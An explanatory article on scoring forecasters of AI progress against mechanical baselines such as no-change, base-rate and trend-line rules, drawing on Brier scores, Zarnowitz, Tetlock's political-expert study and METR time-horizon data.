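# Testing AI Forecasters Against Simple Mechanical Rules

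## What is a mechanical baseline for a forecaster?

A mechanical baseline is a forecast that a fixed rule produces from data available on the forecast date, with no judgement about the individual question. Two examples of such rules are "tomorrow will be like today" and "output will grow next year at its average rate of the past decade". Meteorologists and economists have long scored human forecasters against such rules. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the same with political experts, and researchers now do it with people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The aim is to learn how much of a forecaster's accuracy anyone could have matched by applying a formula.

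Suppose two groups forecast scores on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. One group expects large gains on nearly every benchmark, and the other expects small ones. Two years later, scores have risen sharply and the first group's forecasts turn out to be much more accurate. Its members may have understood which benchmarks would improve and when, but they would also have beaten the other group by giving the same high answer to every question, because high answers happened to be right in that period. Their win is equally good evidence for both explanations.

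A disposition is a general lean towards fast or slow forecasts that does not vary with the facts of the question. Insight is information about individual questions that leads the forecaster to go above the baseline when the outcome will be above it, and below when the outcome will be below. Suppose the recent trend points to a gain of 20 percentage points on each of two benchmarks. A forecaster who leans fast predicts 30 for both, while one who claims insight predicts 30 for one and 10 for the other. If the gains are 35 and 5, the first forecaster is off by 5 and 25 points, and the second by 5 on each. If both gains are 35, the first is off by 5 on each and the second by 5 and 25, so the forecaster who tried to tell the benchmarks apart looks worse.

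### The forecasters and their questions

Studies of AI forecasting usually compare domain experts, superforecasters and the public. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of the subject and superforecasters for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever their background. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the fast AI outcomes that then occurred.

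Such differences between groups can persist. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Either a difference in disposition or real knowledge that the other group failed to appreciate could explain this, so persistence alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

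A typical benchmark question gives the current best score and asks for the best score on a later date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people answered questions of this type. On Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks, the best score was 35% when they made their forecasts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, even though progress was fast that year.

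Other questions concern an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In spring 2026, a panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, would record by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting value of 1.5 hours. For some other questions, the forecaster divides 100% probability among a set of ranges.

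### The rules, and what each one tests

Each rule serves as a null model, the simplest process that could have produced a result. A forecaster gets credit for skill only to the extent that it outperforms the rule. In meteorology, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, since a forecaster may be accurate simply because the weather is easy to predict.

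The equal-probabilities rule assigns the same probability to every possible answer. A forecaster who confidently backs a wrong answer scores worse than this rule, so one group can beat another merely because the other was overconfident. If the rule also beats the losing group, overconfidence may explain the loss.

The no-change rule forecasts that the latest value or the status quo will persist. When it scores about as well as the winning forecaster, the questions were probably about things that hardly changed, so caution was enough. The rule's forecast can depend heavily on the date it is made. METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026, three days before a survey on that question closed, so a no-change forecast made on the survey's last day was twice as high as one made on the first.

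The base-rate rule gives each outcome the frequency it had in a class of earlier cases. Comparing a forecaster with this rule tests whether the forecaster knew anything beyond how often such things happen. In a famous failure of this test, the American weather forecaster John Finley issued 2,803 tornado forecasts in the 1880s and claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6%. NOAA, the US weather agency, points out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast no tornado.

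The trend-line rule forecasts that the recent rate of change will continue. A group may have won by extending the trend on a chart in the same way, which is sensible enough but needs no expertise.

The always-predict-fast rule puts most of its probability on the fastest outcomes offered, whatever the question. It tests whether the winners could have done well just by leaning toward fast outcomes, without judging each question individually. A subtler version, the shifted trend-line rule, moves the trend-line forecast by the same amount on every question to match a group's average optimism. It tests whether the group contributed anything beyond reading the trend and adding a constant.

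Suppose the best score on a benchmark has risen from 25% to 40% in the past year, and the question is whether in a year it will be below 45%, from 45% to just under 60%, from 60% to just under 75%, or 75% and above. The trend line predicts 55%. If the group under study has averaged 10 points above trend across all its questions, the shifted trend line predicts 65%. Both rules give a single number, which has to be converted into probabilities. Here the range that contains the number gets 70% and each of the others gets 10%. Always-predict-fast gives 70% to the top range and 10% to each of the others. For the base rate, suppose 20 earlier benchmarks started the year near 40%, and 3, 8, 6 and 3 of them made gains that would put this score in the four ranges, in order. The base rate then gives those ranges 15%, 40%, 30% and 15%.

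| Rule | Below 45% | 45–60% | 60–75% | 75% and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| No-change | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Base-rate | 15% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Trend-line | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Shifted trend-line | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Always-predict-fast | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |

### Scoring a forecast

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the standard score for probability forecasts. For each possible answer to a question, the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome is squared, with the outcome counted as 1 if that answer came true and 0 if it did not. The squares are added up for each question, and the totals are averaged over all questions. The average runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete certainty in wrong answers. Forecasters get their best expected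 score by stating the probabilities they believe.

Now let two invented groups answer the benchmark question. The fast group gives the four ranges 5%, 20%, 35% and 40%, and the slow group gives them 20%, 45%, 25% and 10%. If the score reaches 80%, the fast group's Brier score is 0.05² + 0.20² + 0.35² + (0.40 − 1)² = 0.525. The same sum for everyone, and for a year in which the score reaches only 50%, gives this:

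| Forecast | Brier score if outcome is 80% | Brier score if outcome is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast group | 0.525 | 0.925 |
| Slow group | 1.115 | 0.415 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| No-change | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Base-rate | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| Trend-line | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| Shifted trend-line | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Always-predict-fast | 0.12 | 1.32 |

In the fast year, the fast group easily beats the slow group and most of the rules, but always-predict-fast beats it by a wide margin. The table also shows a weakness of the Brier score for ordered ranges. At an outcome of 80%, the no-change and trend-line rules tie, although the trend line's prediction of 55% was much closer than the no-change prediction of 40%. The ranked probability score accounts for this distance by using cumulative probabilities, and gives the trend line 0.49 and no change 0.65, where lower is better.

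A Brier score is hard to interpret by itself, because even an uninformed forecast's score depends on the format. Equal probabilities score 0.75 on a question with four ranges and 0.5 on one with two. For yes-or-no questions, many authors use just the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which halves the 0.5 to 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI systems as forecasters, therefore gives 0.25 as the score of an uninformed 50% forecast.

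The skill score resolves the ambiguity. It is 1 minus the forecaster's error divided by the baseline's error, which is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain had an error of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have had an error of 0.42. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55.

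Brier also considered a case that bears directly on AI, in which the climate records had suggested a 20% chance of rain. Repeating 20% every time would have scored 0.44. A forecaster who knew only that the period would be wetter than usual, and therefore said 30% every time, would have improved the score by 0.02. Telling the wet occasions from the dry ones improved it by a further 0.23. Brier thought the first improvement deserved credit, because a forecaster who can foresee a departure from normal over a whole period should use that ability. The score combines both kinds of improvement, so anyone who wants to know which kind a group of forecasters achieved has to break down the total.

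The fast group's skill score in the 80% year depends on the baseline. It is 0.30 against equal probabilities, 0.60 against the trend line, and about −3.4 against always-predict-fast. These figures come from a single question, and the Joint Working Group warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples.

The usual measure for numeric forecasts is squared error, the gap between forecast and outcome multiplied by itself. The median Cybench forecast missed by 20 points, a squared error of 400. A no-change forecast would have missed by 47 points, a squared error of 2,209, so the skill score is 1 − 400/2,209, or 0.82. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-engineering problems, the median forecast in the same survey was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. That miss was only 7.1 points, but the skill score is lower, at 0.40, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 71.7%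 around the time of the survey, and a no-change forecast from there would have missed by just 9.2 points. Starting the no-change rule from the earlier best score of 55% would raise the skill score for the same forecast to 0.92, so it is worth checking what data a baseline uses before believing the result.

### Zarnowitz's yardsticks

The economist Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, objected that average errors measure only the distance from "the unattainable ideal of no error" and don't account for how hard the variable was to predict. A series' past record contains useful information that a forecaster should use, so he divided the error of each set of published forecasts by the error of a mechanical extrapolation from that record. A ratio below 1 means the forecasters did better than the rule.

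For US gross national product (GNP), the country's total output, from 1953 to 1963, the no-change rule had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of $24.6 billion. Projecting the latest change cut this to $19.3 billion, and projecting the average past change, which is a trend-line rule, cut it to $15.3 billion. The best set of forecasts, which Zarnowitz labelled G, had an error of $7.9 billion, or 0.52 of the trend line's. Set E's error of $16.7 billion was well below the no-change rule's (a ratio of 0.68) but higher than the trend line's (a ratio of 1.09).

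Comparing errors with a baseline can also reverse the ranking of whole subjects. In set F, forecasts missed by 1.69 percentage points for consumer spending and 7.20 for private investment, so the forecasters looked better on consumption by raw error. As a ratio to the trend line's error, however, their error was 1.015 for consumption and 0.567 for investment. Consumption had risen so steadily that a straight line tracked it at least as well as the forecasters did, while investment swung more and the forecasters did much better than the line. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench show the same contrast.

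Zarnowitz called his rules minimal standards, good for screening out poor forecasts but not enough to show that the remaining ones are good. He also considered an extreme rule that predicts a turning point in the economy on every occasion. It never misses a turn, but it produces the greatest possible number of false alarms. Like always-predict-fast, it makes the same prediction every time, so it would look very accurate in a period full of turns.

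Zarnowitz's most useful finding here is that total error can hide a forecaster's ability to tell good years from bad. The trend line predicted nearly the same growth in GNP every year. It got the average about right, but its predicted changes had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual ones (the maximum is 1). For set E the correlation was 0.64. The set E forecasters could tell good years from bad far better than the trend line could, yet their total error was larger. A likely cause is that they predicted too little growth, which Zarnowitz found forecasters of the time often did.

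## How did political experts fare against simple algorithms?

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with formulas long before anyone scored political experts' forecasts. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl explained that a clinician can weigh information about a person case by case, or a formula can combine the same information using fixed weights. He collected about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would do well in training, break parole or recover from mental illness. In nearly all of them, the formula was at least as accurate as the clinician.

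Robyn Dawes went further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). His simplest formulas put a few relevant facts about each case on a common scale and add them up with equal weights, and even these tended to beat expert judges. Dawes thought people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. So when a formula beats the experts, it doesn't mean they were ignorant, because someone who knew the subject had to choose the facts.

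Formulas have less usable data in politics, where much of the evidence is hard to put into numbers and it is often unclear which earlier cases a new one resembles. Experts might therefore do better than formulas there, and Philip Tetlock's study is the main test of whether they do.

### What Tetlock asked

Tetlock collected forecasts for almost twenty years, until 2003, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In the opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he explained that partisans tend to score their own performance, and that he wanted standards of accuracy that would apply to every side. His 284 participants made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. They made forecasts inside and outside their specialities, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-informed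 outsiders, whom he called dilettantes. He asked, for example, whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would remove Gorbachev and whether Canada would break up.

Most questions had three possible answers: the status quo, more of something, or less of it. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that participants rated each answer from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. For a question about economic growth, the answers might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

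Reports of the study's size differ. *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (Swanson, 2005) reposts a *New Yorker* review that gives 82,361 forecasts, while *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives about 28,000 predictions. Both figures probably describe the same data. A third of 82,361 is about 27,450, so the larger figure seems to be a count of probabilities, with three per question, and the smaller one a count of questions.

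### Calibration and discrimination

Tetlock scored accuracy in two parts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 10% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who gives every event the same probability may be perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

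To calculate calibration error and discrimination, the scorer groups the answers by the probability that the forecaster gave them. For each group, the scorer squares the gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that came true. The calibration error is the average of these squares, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Discrimination is the same weighted average, but for the gap between the share that came true in each group and the share that came true overall. The average squared error of the forecasts equals the calibration error minus the discrimination, plus a fixed amount that depends only on how often the answers came true overall.

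Suppose an expert answers 30 three-way questions, each time giving 80% to one answer and 10% to each of the others. The favoured answer comes true 15 times. Guessing would get 10 right, so this expert knows something. But the answers given 80% came true 50% of the time, and those given 10% came true 25% of the time. A more cautious expert favours the same answers but gives them 50%, and the others 25% each.

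| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Confident expert | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.760 |
| Cautious expert | 0 | 0.014 | 0.625 |

With the same real knowledge, the cautious expert beats equal chances and the confident expert loses to it. This matters for the most famous claim about Tetlock's study, that experts did worse than monkeys throwing darts. The *New Yorker* review that Swanson reposted made this claim about calibration alone, and equal chances is almost impossible to beat on that measure. When a question has three possible answers, exactly one comes true, so a rule that gives each a third is perfectly calibrated overall and requires no knowledge. On the combined score, the experts did slightly better than equal chances.

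### The competing algorithms

Tetlock compared his experts with several mechanical rules. The growth question illustrates how the rules differ. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a country grew by 4% last year, which is in the top range.

The equal-chances rule, which Tetlock nicknamed the chimp, gives each range a one-third probability. Tetlock also used three versions of a base-rate rule, which ignores the country's current situation. The restrictive version takes its frequencies from a narrow class of cases. For example, if the country's growth was in the low range in two of the past ten years, the middle range in five and the top range in three, the rule gives 20%, 50% and 30%. The expansive version uses a much wider class, such as all countries, and might give 40%, 35% and 25%.

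A third version, the contemporary base rate, uses the outcome frequencies from the period the experts were forecasting. Nobody could have known these in advance, so it isn't a true mechanical baseline, but it is still a useful comparison. It shows how well someone would have done if they knew exactly how common each outcome would be but couldn't tell one case from another.

The case-specific extrapolation rules use only the recent past of the case in question and predict more of the same. Growth was in the top range, so both rules give that range the highest probability. The cautious rule might give it 50% and the other two ranges 25% each, while the aggressive rule might give it 80% and the others 10% each. The rules differ only in confidence, like the two experts in the table.

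The most elaborate competitors were generalised autoregressive distributed lag models. "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts a quantity partly from its own earlier values, and "distributed lag" means that it also uses earlier values of other quantities, whose effects may be spread over several periods. The modeller first estimates from historical data how much weight each of these values should get, then puts in the latest values. A very small model of this kind might be:

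growth next year = 1.2 + 0.5 × growth this year − 0.2 × interest rate this year

With growth at 4% and interest at 5%, the model predicts 1.2 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 2.2%, in the middle range. The size of its past errors determines how much probability goes to the other two ranges. Unlike the extrapolation rules, such a model can predict that a boom will end. The comparison with experts is fair only if the weights come from data available before the forecasts.

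### Who beat whom

Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the book's scores for every competitor, on a scale where the average expert scores zero and higher is better. Tetlock distinguishes foxes, experts who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, from hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Formal time-series models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation | 0.035 |
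| Aggressive extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Contemporary base rate | 0.00 |
| Equal chances | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Restrictive base rate, recent past | −0.025 |
| Expansive base rate, recent past | −0.045 |

Experts lost to simple extrapolation but not to the base rates that a forecaster could have known at the time, so the common summary of the book, that experts lost to simple algorithms, is only partly true. Both base rates from the recent past did worse than assigning equal chances to each outcome. The contemporary base rate did better than either, which suggests that the frequencies of the outcomes had changed, making the recent past a poor guide. Choosing the expansive base rate as the baseline would therefore make political experts look good, while choosing cautious extrapolation would make them look bad.

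The average expert tied with the contemporary base rate, so all of an expert's knowledge of individual countries was about as useful, overall, as knowing how often each outcome would occur. The experts did know some things about individual cases, but they lost much of the benefit through overconfidence.

Accounts of the study disagree about whether the foxes beat extrapolation. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reproduces one of the book's charts and concludes that simple extrapolation of each case beat all the humans. Gardner and Tetlock say that the foxes, the better group of experts, would have beaten the chimp and "sometimes even the extrapolation algorithm", though not by much. Tetlock's own account should carry more weight, and the two are easy to reconcile if the chart shows group averages. On average the foxes scored below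 both extrapolation rules, but some foxes, or foxes on some questions, did better, so Kokotajlo's conclusion is too strong.

The formal models beat all the human forecasters, and there is no such disagreement about that result. According to a passage from the book quoted on Overcoming Bias, the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs explained less than 7%, while the models explained 47% on average. Gardner and Tetlock still warn against trusting such models too far. They cite Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on sophisticated models and collapsed in 1998, as a reminder that algorithms can work well for a time and then fail.

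Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people without expertise, did worst. Collins calls their performance "truly woeful" and complains that commentators rarely mention it. The experts had clearly learned something that the students hadn't. But specialists did about as well as dilettantes, so extra knowledge seems to have stopped helping early on. Gardner and Tetlock put that point at about the knowledge of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

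### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock looked for traits that correlated with accuracy. Education, years of experience, access to classified information and being on the left or the right made no significant difference. More famous experts made slightly worse forecasts. A scale from "doomsters" to "boomsters" measured optimism about human potential, and was the closest thing in his data to a measure of whether experts leaned towards fast or slow progress. It correlated only weakly with accuracy. Style of thinking had the strongest relationship with accuracy, which is why the book gives so much attention to foxes and hedgehogs.

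Overcoming Bias reports that foxes forecast better inside their own fields than outside them, whereas hedgehogs forecast worse in their own fields, possibly because knowing more gave them more material to defend their big idea. Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes, which they explained away. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review that shares the book's title, compares how far each group changed its views with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. After a wrong forecast, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. After a correct one, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

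Hedgehogs did much better as a crowd than individually. Collins notes that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. It was also about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Some hedgehogs were extreme optimists and others extreme pessimists, so their errors cancelled out. Much of their error came from disposition, as described in the previous section, and averaging removes that kind of error only when a group's members lean in different directions.

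### Too much change

As a group, the experts gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. LeCompte reports that specialists made this error more than dilettantes, and hedgehogs more than foxes. He attributes the hedgehogs' poor results to this error, since foxes were more willing to predict modest or no change.

One of Tetlock's experiments suggests why specialists did worse than dilettantes. He asked participants to consider detailed scenarios before giving probabilities. The scenarios for Quebec's future, for example, combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. When participants judged only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When they judged the detailed scenarios, the total averaged 158%, and for foxes it was 209%. Imagining how something might happen made it seem more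 likely. This effect was stronger for specialists than for dilettantes, and stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of stability. Someone who knows a country well can think of many ways its government might fall, but it is harder to make a story out of the government staying in place, even though that may be the most likely outcome.

The exercise also made the foxes less accurate. After they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs', so an open mind is not always an advantage.

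Tetlock gives a simpler example of people doing worse because they looked for patterns. *Why prediction is pointless* (Collins, 2016) reprints his account of a class of Yale students competing with a rat to predict which side of a maze would contain food. The food appeared at random, 60% of the time on the left. The rat learned to choose the left and was right about 60% of the time. The students searched for a pattern, chose left on roughly 60% of trials, and were right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Tetlock concludes that if incumbents win 80% of elections and a forecaster knows little else, the forecaster should predict that the incumbent will win.

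The foxes' advantage could also come partly from a lean, in their case towards the status quo, in a period when the status quo often lasted. Their higher discrimination scores don't rule this out. If the status quo persists half the time, a rule that gives it 50% on every question and each kind of change 25% gets exactly the same scores as the cautious expert in the earlier table, including the score for discrimination, without using any facts about any country. Comparing the foxes with mechanical rules is a better check, and on average they scored below cautious extrapolation. They may still have known things that the rule didn't take into account, but we can't tell from their total score.

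The political experts erred by predicting too much change, whereas forecasts of AI benchmarks have often predicted too little.

### Were the questions unfair to experts?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the study but thought it understated what experts know. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he pointed out that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find dumb, which removed the subjects on which they have reached a solid consensus. In Caplan's view, Tetlock had shown that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, not that they are wrong about the core findings of their fields. Caplan also argued, as Collins puts it, that the answer format helped random guesses by excluding absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent.

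Caplan is right that the chimp's score, which comes from giving every outcome an equal chance, depends on the choice of questions. Experts would have looked far better beside it on a set with many easy questions. His argument is much weaker against extrapolation, which beat the average expert on the same hard questions in the same format. Adding easy questions might not have changed that. For example, no one needed expertise to know that war would not break out in Scandinavia in the 1990s, but predicting "more of the same" also gives the right answer. To beat extrapolation, experts would need questions on which their consensus correctly predicts a break with the past. There may be many of these, but Tetlock's study can't show whether there are. The economist Robin Hanson commented under Caplan's post that his was a fine hypothesis and that he hoped someone would test it.

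Another defence is that the participants had nothing at stake in the survey and probably answered many questions without much thought. Collins accepts this as a partial excuse, but wonders why they did no better in their own fields, where they should already have had a considered view.

John Cochrane, a professor of finance, made a different objection. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), he argued that nobody can do well at unconditional forecasts like Tetlock's, and that hedgehogs are good at important conditional ones, such as how output would respond to a large stimulus. This might be true, and Tetlock's results don't contradict it, but it is hard to check because conditional forecasts are difficult to score. If the government doesn't adopt the stimulus, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast, and if it does, many other things also affect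 output.

Tetlock tested several other defences himself. Some participants said that a forecast had been nearly right, that it had erred on the safe side, or that bold forecasts deserved extra credit when they came true. He adjusted the scores for each of these defences and for the difficulty of the questions. LeCompte reports that no reasonable adjustment let the hedgehogs catch up with the foxes. Credit for near misses could close the gap only if it was implausibly generous. Other hedgehogs said that the questions covered too short a period to reveal the long-run trends they understood. Tetlock replied that hedgehogs disagreed with each other about those trends, so most of them had to be wrong.

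In 2010 the journal *Critical Review* published a symposium on Tetlock's book. One contributor thought Tetlock had been too pessimistic about models. This critic argued that certain models had, by Tetlock's own standards, beaten both experts and rival models, with hundreds of forecasts published in advance and few false alarms. This adds to the case against unaided judgement, since it suggests that experts can do better by building a formal model than by relying on intuition. Other readers used Tetlock's results to argue against technocracy, saying that people who can't predict which broad range growth will fall into are unlikely to foresee the effects of their policies.

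Tetlock replied to the symposium and has since rejected the view that experts have nothing to offer. He and Gardner criticised cynics who use the study to justify "populist know-nothingism", and pointed to the foxes' modest but real insight. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he called it a misconception that he thought experts were useless. On some types of question, however, experts know less than they think, and on others they have trouble beating very simple benchmarks.

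### Later tournaments and markets

Tetlock's next project produced much better human forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament with five teams and a control group on geopolitical questions, most of which looked less than a year ahead. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of volunteers, combined their forecasts, and moved the result closer to 0 or 100% because averaging makes forecasts too cautious. In an account that Kokotajlo quotes, the team beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Kokotajlo takes these figures to be percentage reductions in Brier score.

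These impressive margins were measured against a control group of people, so they don't show how the team would have done against extrapolation. A rule that gave every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.53 in the tournament's second year. The best individual, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, which is about 74% less error. About 70% of the superforecasters, the top 2% of the volunteers, kept that status from one year to the next. Luck can't explain this, but a steady lean towards the status quo could explain some of it if most questions ended in no change. Scoring a no-change rule on the same questions would have shown how much.

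The project also found that good forecasters use mechanical rules. A training module that took about an hour improved accuracy in all four years. Of the principles that forecasters recorded applying, only comparing the case with a class of similar ones had a significant positive relationship with accuracy. Tetlock advises starting from the base rate for that class and then adjusting for the details of the case. In his earlier study, base rates had been even less accurate than assigning equal chances to every outcome, but there they were used alone, and no one could choose a better comparison class for each question or correct the result.

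Tetlock is more doubtful about longer forecasts. In a class published by Edge (2015), he estimated that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. He said that hardly anyone in his earlier tournaments did appreciably better than random guessing on questions about five years ahead, and that those who did were still no better than simple extrapolation. Skill at forecasting a few months ahead is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting several years ahead.

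Simple rules have also done well against prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so that the price serves as a probability. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films. The markets did better, but by a surprisingly small margin in squared error, calibration and discrimination. Two or three pieces of information were enough to get nearly all the accuracy that any method achieved. Since traders have money at stake and can use whatever they know, this suggests that little else could be known about those events in advance, or at least that nobody knew much more.

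## How are trend lines and base rates turned into forecasts of AI benchmarks?

Most of Tetlock's questions offered three answers, so "more of the same" translated directly into a forecast. AI benchmark scores keep rising, and a rule for them has to state how high a score will be on a particular date. Two people can both extend the trend and get answers that differ by a factor of three, because they start from different points, go back to different years or draw the chart on different scales. A trend line is only a mechanical baseline once someone has settled those choices, preferably before the outcome comes in. The steps, in order, are:

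1. Freeze the data. Use only values that were public on the forecast date, and save a copy, because organisations revise old scores.
2. Take the running record, which is the best score that any system had reached by each date.
3. Choose a scale on which steady progress looks like a straight line. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as time horizons and the amount of computation that goes into training AI systems, this is a logarithmic scale. For percentages it is log-odds, a scale that stretches out the distances near 0 and 100%.
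4. Choose a window, meaning how far back the data should go.
5. Fit a straight line to the records in the window, usually the one that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between line and points.
6. Project the line to the date in the question and convert the result back into ordinary units.
7. Spread probability around the projection according to how far the same rule missed in the past.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding tools, follows most of these steps with METR's time horizons. It fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon twice, once with data from 2019 onwards and once with data from 2023 onwards, and projects when each line will reach a working day, week, month or year. To get a range of dates, it resamples the AI models 10,000 times and refits the line each time. These ranges account for uncertainty from which models are in the data but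 not from METR's choice of tasks, so using them as probabilities for METR's next measurement would probably be overconfident.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length (for times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours). Where it has no reliable times, it relies mainly on estimates. Each AI system then tries every task several times. As METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions, the horizon comes from fitting this curve to the results:

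probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance. According to METR's updates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this line fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either steady growth in minutes or a hyperbola, a curve that goes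 to infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and because tiny differences in the data can put the curve's upper limit almost anywhere when only its lower half is visible.

Doublings of an AI system's time horizon may not all be equally hard, even though they look equal on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but that the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

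This affects the choice of window. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), so the record crossed nearly all of the flat stretch between those two systems. The mix of tasks may explain some of the fast growth in that period, but it can't explain all of it, because fast growth continued after the record had passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

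In January 2026, METR expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and measured some of the systems again. METR (2026) published these 50% horizons, in minutes:

| AI system | Original suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

When METR expanded its task suite, the estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend line became steeper. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed. A baseline for 2025 built from the expanded suite would use information that no forecaster had in 2025, so the first step is to freeze the data.

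### Nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 273 days later. To project from the first to the second, multiply the starting horizon by 2 for every doubling time that passes:

forecast = starting horizon × 2^(days ahead / doubling time)

A doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, gives a forecast of 60 × 2^(273/207) = 60 × 2.49, or about 150 minutes, but METR measured 320 minutes.

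METR's January 2026 release reported much shorter doubling times, including 88.6 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, a 60-minute horizon grows to 508 minutes, which is more than 50% too high. Nobody could have used this estimate in 2025 anyway, since it partly depends on the horizon of Opus 4.5 itself.

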